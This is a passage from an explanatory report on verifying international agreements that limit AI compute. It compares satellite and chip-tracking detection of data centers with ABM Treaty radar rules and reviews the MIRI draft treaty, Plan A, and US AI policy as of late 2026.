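| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 398 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 42 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months | 321 MW |

The radar at Thule was one of the fastest large radars to build, and it took four years. The Colossus 1 data center had 100,000 accelerators little more than four months after work began. Larger data centers take longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2½ years from land clearing to one gigawatt, though Colossus 2 came close to one gigawatt in less than 16 months.

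The warning is shorter than these times, because analysts first have to notice the work and recognize what it is. Epoch AI says free, low-resolution images of a site are available about every three days, weather permitting. An analyst already watching a suspected site could therefore date the clearing quite closely, which at Abilene would have given well over a year of warning. But the land may have been cleared for a warehouse or a factory. In May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, the future Ajman site had only fenced construction yards and some storage units.

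The equipment that identifies a data center arrives much later. At Abilene, chillers were in place at the first building three months before it was fully running. At Colossus 2 the 121 chillers were visible about six weeks before the first cluster started. A finished roof is an earlier sign, since Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from that point to operation, but it is also a more ambiguous one. This gives a range of warning times for a new site:

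| Sign that convinces the analysts | Approximate warning before first operation |
|---|---|
| Land clearing at a site already under suspicion | 16 months at Abilene, 8 months at Colossus 2 |
| Completed roof | 5 months |
| Cooling equipment | 6 weeks to 3 months |

American analysts missed the Krasnoyarsk radar for at least a year and a half. A delay that long would cover the entire construction period of four of the six data centers. Satellites now photograph the ground far more often, so such a delay is unlikely for a gigawatt site built in the open, but analysts have much less time to detect a data center during construction than they had for a radar.

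Expansion of a known site is easier to foresee than a new site, because analysts can follow new clearings and foundations and compare them with earlier phases. Microsoft's Wisconsin site has 369 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW. These forecasts can still be wrong by months. In the spring of 2026, two buildings at Abilene looked finished from above, but a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that they were not yet running. Epoch AI moved its date for them from April 1 to late May.

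Getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. Much of that wait can pass without visible work on the site, so it adds less warning time than its length suggests. Builders can also avoid some of the wait. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

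### What the images miss

Photographs cannot show whether a data center is training new models or serving existing ones to users, because the same chips can do both in the same building with the same cooling. Thermal images could at best show how much power the site was using. Large AI sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

Satellite images also do not show whose work the chips are doing. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Epoch AI found no major change at the site between February and mid-June apart from some solar panels. The user or purpose of an existing data center can therefore change without satellites detecting it, much as the United States converted its warning radars to missile defense mainly with new software.

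Many small sites can add up to a large amount of compute. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That seems optimistic for a site nobody has reported. The Federation concentrated its study on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warned that even these may look too generic to find unless analysts already know where they are. Epoch AI likewise expects to miss many sites below 100 MW. More efficient chips make the problem worse, because they let a site of the same power hold more compute. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6 times a year, as it has recently, a 10 MW site will be able to hold about four times as much compute after three years.

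Splitting a project among several sites requires fast connections between them. According to *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft already links its large Fairwater sites in different states so that they can train models together. The chips for one training run therefore no longer have to be in one place. But each Fairwater site is conspicuous on its own, so the example does not prove that hundreds of small sites would work as well.

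A large site can also look ordinary. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, although its cooling and power equipment soon made it recognizable as a data center. At New Carlisle, Amazon cools more than a gigawatt of computers with outside air, without the external equipment that Epoch AI's cooling model uses to estimate capacity. The researchers relied instead on permits, backup generators and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running there. In a country that published no such information, they could still have seen the buildings but would have estimated their capacity much less accurately. Epoch AI expects this cooling design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

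Deliberate concealment is harder to judge, because public researchers have mostly studied companies that were not trying to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place compared with underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. Large training runs need frequent repairs by hand. During one 54-day run on 16,384 accelerators, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. A state willing to pay for many spare parts might still be able to train models underwater, but Teague and colleagues think satellites would be most likely to find the site during construction and maintenance.

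Computing in orbit would leave only the factory, the launch site and the antennas visible on the ground. It is still done on a small scale. China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* describes satellites that use AI to scan their own images, and an AI assistant aboard the Tiangong space station. A 100 MW data center in orbit would need about 250,000 square meters of solar panels, given sunlight of about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter and panels that convert 30 percent of it. Telescopes and radars on the ground could easily find a structure of that size, but the same capacity spread over thousands of satellites might look like any other large constellation.

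### Electricity and chip records

Power use can reveal a large hidden site more easily than a small one. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips needs about as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines to facilities of that size are visible even in public satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that burying the lines would take a long time and that the work would be visible. A factory could provide some cover, since aluminum smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power.

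Smaller sites are hard to identify from their electricity use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), about 5,000 H100s need only 6 MW, and a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts of capacity across such sites in secret. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for data centers.

Chip records account for more AI chips than satellite images do, at least by owner. Using figures from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Researchers had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of all the chips, though Epoch AI's coverage of sites has grown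 since then.

Between hundreds of thousands and several million chips thus had no known owner. Colossus 1, by comparison, has about 230,000. Many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belonged to ordinary businesses that had not disclosed them, but the records could not rule out a secret cluster. At the power use given above, hiding a million H100s in sites of no more than 10 MW would take about 120 sites, each of which would need staff, electricity and network connections. Informants or utility records might expose some of these sites even if satellites did not.

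Supply records are also reliable only if buyers are honest about resale. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from Nvidia. Comparing imports with installed chips can reveal such a gap, but not where the missing chips went. Epoch AI estimates smuggling into China in two ways, one using evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other using evidence of their resale, since a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

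New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those plants could count accelerators before they shipped, but they could not find the millions already sold.

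## Proposals to limit AI through large computing sites

Several groups have proposed agreements between states that would limit AI by limiting the compute it uses. Inspectors can count chips, but not the better algorithms and data that also improve AI. In an early version from 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that states track chips from the factory and rerun declared training runs to check them. Later proposals set numerical limits, and some specify what happens to a country that exceeds them.

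### Limits on training runs and chips

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fifteen-article draft agreement by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their draft would halt work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

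The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. The draft also requires any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept at a declared, monitored site.

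The two limits fit together. If n chips with a peak rate r work at a fraction u of that rate for a time T, they perform

C = nruT

operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and half of that is an optimistic but realistic rate in practice. Sixteen H100s therefore reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare these limits with those in *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column applies the equation above to each ban.

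| Proposal | Training runs banned above | License or monitoring above | Processing speed banned above | H100s that reach the banned level in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | No limit | 32 |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ | No limit | No limit | 320 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | 32,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100,000 H100-equivalents | 32,000 |

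A higher limit is much easier to verify. Satellites can probably find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, and breaking the 10²⁷ limit within a year takes three times as many chips. But that limit would also allow models trained with over 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI limit is so much stricter that 32 chips can break it in a year. Even 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container cooled by units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Satellites would therefore be of very little use in enforcing the MIRI limit, which would depend on sales records, informants and inspections.

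The AI Futures Project released a newer proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes it as a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute and train models only in audited clusters. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan calls for tracking 98.5 percent of chips. If that figure applied to the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, about 300,000 would remain untracked, more than Colossus 1 holds. These chips would matter much less if their owners could not gather them in one place.

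### Inspections and chip-based checks

Under the MIRI draft, countries would register their covered clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. For a training run that needs approval, the developer would hand over the code and give supervised access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing.

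*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A registered site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, enough to break the limit, in less than three hours, so monthly visits would prove little about whether it had complied.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to watch chips more closely but does not propose a cap of its own. The methods could check compliance with many rules, including one requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

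| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps records of its own activity | The supplier may have tampered with it |
| Network taps | A separate device copies the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements show how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems |
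| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Hard for third parties to verify |

To verify how a data center is used, its owner would declare what the chips computed, and inspectors would rerun part of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration is probably true for that part. The inspectors would then compare the total declared work with the amount the site's power use implies. A large gap would suggest that the chips also did something else.

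Baker and colleagues think each of the six methods could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that people will probably be able to circumvent the three technical ones until engineers solve the problems listed in the study. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Their study covers thousands of chips working for several months. By the equation above, 5,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, but they would pass the MIRI limit in just over two days.

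All of the technical methods also require inspectors to know where the chips are. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing one monitoring system, does not cover how to find unknown data centers. It describes this as an important problem whose solutions are more political than technical.

### What happens on a breach

The MIRI draft works on a much faster timetable than the Standing Consultative Commission did. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Its accuser could also request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

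The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Neither could veto a military strike, however, because the draft lets any member act alone on credible evidence of a serious violation, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or bombing data centers. Blocking an inspection would probably count as evidence of guilt, which gives a country some reason to cooperate but also makes any misunderstanding more dangerous.

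The withdrawal clause copies the ABM Treaty's language about "supreme interests" but extends the notice period from six months to twelve. During that year, the departing country must remove or permanently disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, which the ABM Treaty did not require of its parties' radars. A country that wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, so the drafters also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

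### The draft's clauses beside the radar rules

MIRI's researchers borrowed from the ABM Treaty directly. Their draft has nearly the same ban on interfering with national technical means and on deliberate concealment. The four main radar rules also have rough counterparts:

| Subject | ABM Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | No phased array above a potential of three million, with exceptions | No cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
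| Location | New early-warning radars only at the border, facing outward | Large clusters only at registered sites that inspectors can reach |
| Exceptions | Space-tracking and verification radars | Safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other approved uses |
| Other equipment | No ABM capability for air-defense missiles or radars, and no tests in an ABM mode | No networking or rotating of smaller sets of chips to evade the limit |

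The capacity rules are the closest match. Each measures equipment by one number, regardless of its stated purpose, and each uses an existing machine as its reference point, apparently the Missile Site Radar in 1972 and the H100 in the draft. The draft's rule for adding up parts is more thorough than Agreed Statement F's, because it counts chips as one cluster if they are located together, work together or have fast enough connections.

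The radar and chip thresholds differ in how well they hold up over time and in how easy it is to spot equipment that exceeds them. The physics of radar did not change between 1972 and 1990, so a radar at the threshold could still detect objects only as far away as before. Better algorithms, however, let the same 16 chips train a better model each year. A cluster well above the chip threshold also fits in a single room, while an antenna well above the radar threshold was too large to hide.

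Registering sites has less in common with the border rule. That rule limited what a radar could do, because a radar at the border could not track warheads descending on the interior, whereas a data center works equally well anywhere with enough power and a good network. Inspectors only learn from registration where to go, which makes it similar to the rule that confined ABM radars to a few small areas around the capital. Any large cluster outside the registered sites is a violation, whatever its purpose.

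The treaty and the draft make similar exceptions, but the exceptions work differently. The Soviet Union could declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a space-tracking radar and start building. Under the draft, a developer would need approval for an exempt training run above 10²⁴ operations, and the United States or China could veto it, a right much like the one American negotiators gave up in 1972. The veto would prevent some disputes about purpose, but it would also let each government block the other's medical or safety research. Military and intelligence data centers are more likely to cause trouble, because inspections there would be less intrusive, giving a government with something to hide good reason to classify a site.

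The ABM Treaty's ban on converting other equipment to missile defense is the weakest match for AI. Soviet air-defense missiles needed data from large radars to have much chance against warheads, so the United States could watch the radars. Small sets of chips need only data connections to work together, and satellites cannot see those. The draft also covers hardware not originally meant for AI if its owner can effectively repurpose it, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their study. It is still an open question whether such chips could be used for a violation.

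None of these clauses provides the lead time that the radar rules did, because the large clusters already exist. A country with 100,000 H100s at a registered site could expel the inspectors and exceed the training limit the same day. Training a useful model might take much longer, but it would require no new construction that other countries could detect. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this problem. They estimate that destroying the existing chips and the chip factories could make a breakout take a decade or more, but they prefer monitoring because it preserves the benefits of today's AI.

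### Training spread over many sites

A country could try to evade the chip limit by splitting a training run among many small sites. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in a year would take about 2,000 sites with 16 H100s each, and running that many in secret would be difficult. Two such sites would be enough to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations in the same time.

The practical obstacle is communication between sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, a site has to send 200 gigabytes each time. This takes 64 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, the draft's cutoff for networked chips, so the sites would spend most of their time waiting. If a better method let each site work for an hour between exchanges, waiting would take less than 2 percent of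 the time.

The draft would count chips that work together as one cluster, however slow the connection between them, and would ban research on training methods that work outside monitored sites. The cluster rule closes the legal loophole of splitting chips across sites, though inspectors would still have to find those sites. The research ban may delay better methods but cannot eliminate the ones engineers already know.

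Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as sites get smaller, finding hidden ones is the first part of verification to fail. They think states could track new chips from the factory and monitor known sites even under a low threshold. But they do not rule out that a government actively concealing its work could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Algorithms that need less compute

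Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same ability out of reach, a limit would have to fall just as fast:

limit after t years = original limit / 3ᵗ

After three years, the 10²⁴ limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10²². The cluster limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to 0.6 of a chip, so inspectors would have to monitor individual computers. The higher limits would have the same problem later. Passing 10²⁷ operations in a year takes 32,000 H100s at first, but after little more than a year of progress, 10,000 would achieve the same result, and satellites might miss a site that small.

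Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance sevenfold. Their estimate of the overall rate of progress predates the large-scale use of AI in AI research, so the current rate may be higher.

MIRI's draft would also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it would have officials interview researchers and track where they work. The leading companies had perhaps 5,000 technical staff in 2025, so tracking them might be feasible. But a few people with ordinary computers can develop an algorithm without a facility that satellites could identify. If the research limits fail, the compute limits will gradually stop working too.

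This also bears on the charge that chip tracking would lead to mass surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A by comparing the charge to Silicon Valley's habit of treating ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. The defense is convincing for clusters that cost half a million dollars, but it would be much less convincing if the threshold fell to a home computer. MIRI's researchers themselves consider monitoring at that level morally undesirable.

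### Running and copying finished models

A limit on training does not cover what a model does afterward. A developer can give a finished model more compute for each question, which lets it reason longer and solve harder problems. Many copies of a model can also work together on better algorithms.

The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use because its drafters thought, in August 2025, that these models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment is out of date, because by late 2026 AI wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. MIRI's researchers had warned that waiting would force an agreement to cover running models as well as training them, which would require more intrusive checks. One of their simpler measures, slow connections between chips, can prevent training but still lets models run, so it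 would not help if running the model is the danger.

Copying is an even harder problem, because anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many were public. The draft does not try to recall them, but it limits further training of such models to 10²³ operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about ten weeks.

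The United States could watch the demolition of the Krasnoyarsk radar and know it was gone, but deleting an AI model at one site does not show that no copies exist elsewhere. Parties to an AI agreement therefore have to detect a forbidden training run before it ends.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon to count

The commercial value of data centers is another obstacle. The full Safeguard plan would have cost several billion dollars, and its radars had no civilian customers, whereas the backers of Stargate, an American data center program, announced a $500 billion investment. MIRI's researchers respond that owners could keep their data centers and continue selling access to existing models. Smaller owners might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. This arrangement would protect the owners' current business but not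 the profits investors expect from better models.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory." They also expect China to cheat while the United States complies. They think Washington should instead use its control over chips and chip-making tools to deny them to China and its allies, which could work for five to ten years. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

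Dodge and Hochberg's claim that chip time cannot be inspected or capped is too strong, at least for large known sites. They are right that inspectors cannot count what a model is used for, but a training limit applies before the model exists and is measured in chip time, which they name as a unit of competition.

Their own remedy, export controls, also depends on knowing where chips go. As evidence of weak enforcement, they cite servers allegedly shipped through Singapore under false pretenses and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Such evasion would undermine export controls as much as it would a treaty. Their political objection is harder to answer, because a country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to accept limits.

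### How much uncertainty to accept

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, begins with the test ban talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

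Daley expects the same kind of dispute over AI. Engineers can estimate how large a secret training run might escape notice, but governments must decide how large a run to tolerate. Opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Nixon accepted the radar limits without inspections despite the doubt about radars near the threshold, which suggests that the possibility of some cheating need not rule out an agreement.

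Daley argues that more monitoring can also make an agreement less attractive, because records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory trains models or which sites do military work. A government that fears such disclosures will restrict access, which leaves the other side with more doubt and leads it to demand more access. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal whether a country complied and as little else as possible, though he doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile state.

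AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes nearly the opposite position. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and code. This would avoid waiting for new technology, but it would expose the secrets Daley worries about. The plan therefore seems realistic only if both governments fear AI more than each other's spying.

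Daley gives the example of a more modest agreement that would require each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, though neither would have to stop. Like the radar limits, the agreement would mainly provide warning. He accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would not join.

Gan estimates how long such warning would stay sufficient during a pause. In his model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If compute keeps doubling every six months, a secret program moves faster the later it starts, and after two years of the pause, catching up takes only 5.7 months. The other side then has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

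| Conditions in Gan's example | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan assumes the values that governments place on cooperation and takes several other inputs from a scenario. The mechanism is more convincing. One possible remedy, which the radar treaty did not need, is to limit the production of new chips during the pause. The MIRI draft allows such a limit to keep countries from building up spare capacity before they withdraw.

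### Where policy stood in late 2026

In December 2026, no agreement between states limited AI compute. The United States and China were preparing a dialogue on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that neither government had put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes the small number of companies involved as an opportunity, naming three in the United States and six in China, but warns that the opportunity will not last.

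The demand for international limits came partly from inside the industry. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. An agreement would need such tools before it could set a numerical limit.

Most concrete proposals in Washington were domestic. An executive order of June 2026 had begun a classified process for evaluating models, which focused on cybersecurity and was voluntary for companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted mandatory tests that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for independent evaluators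 and regular risk reports. It would also let the government block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed letting the government block risky training runs and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

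Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes them:

| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

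All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would do some of the work that the AI Frontiers proposal would assign to inspectors from two countries. But they would report only to the U.S. government, so their findings would give China no assurance unless the two governments agreed to share them. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to begin, about as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's basic case.
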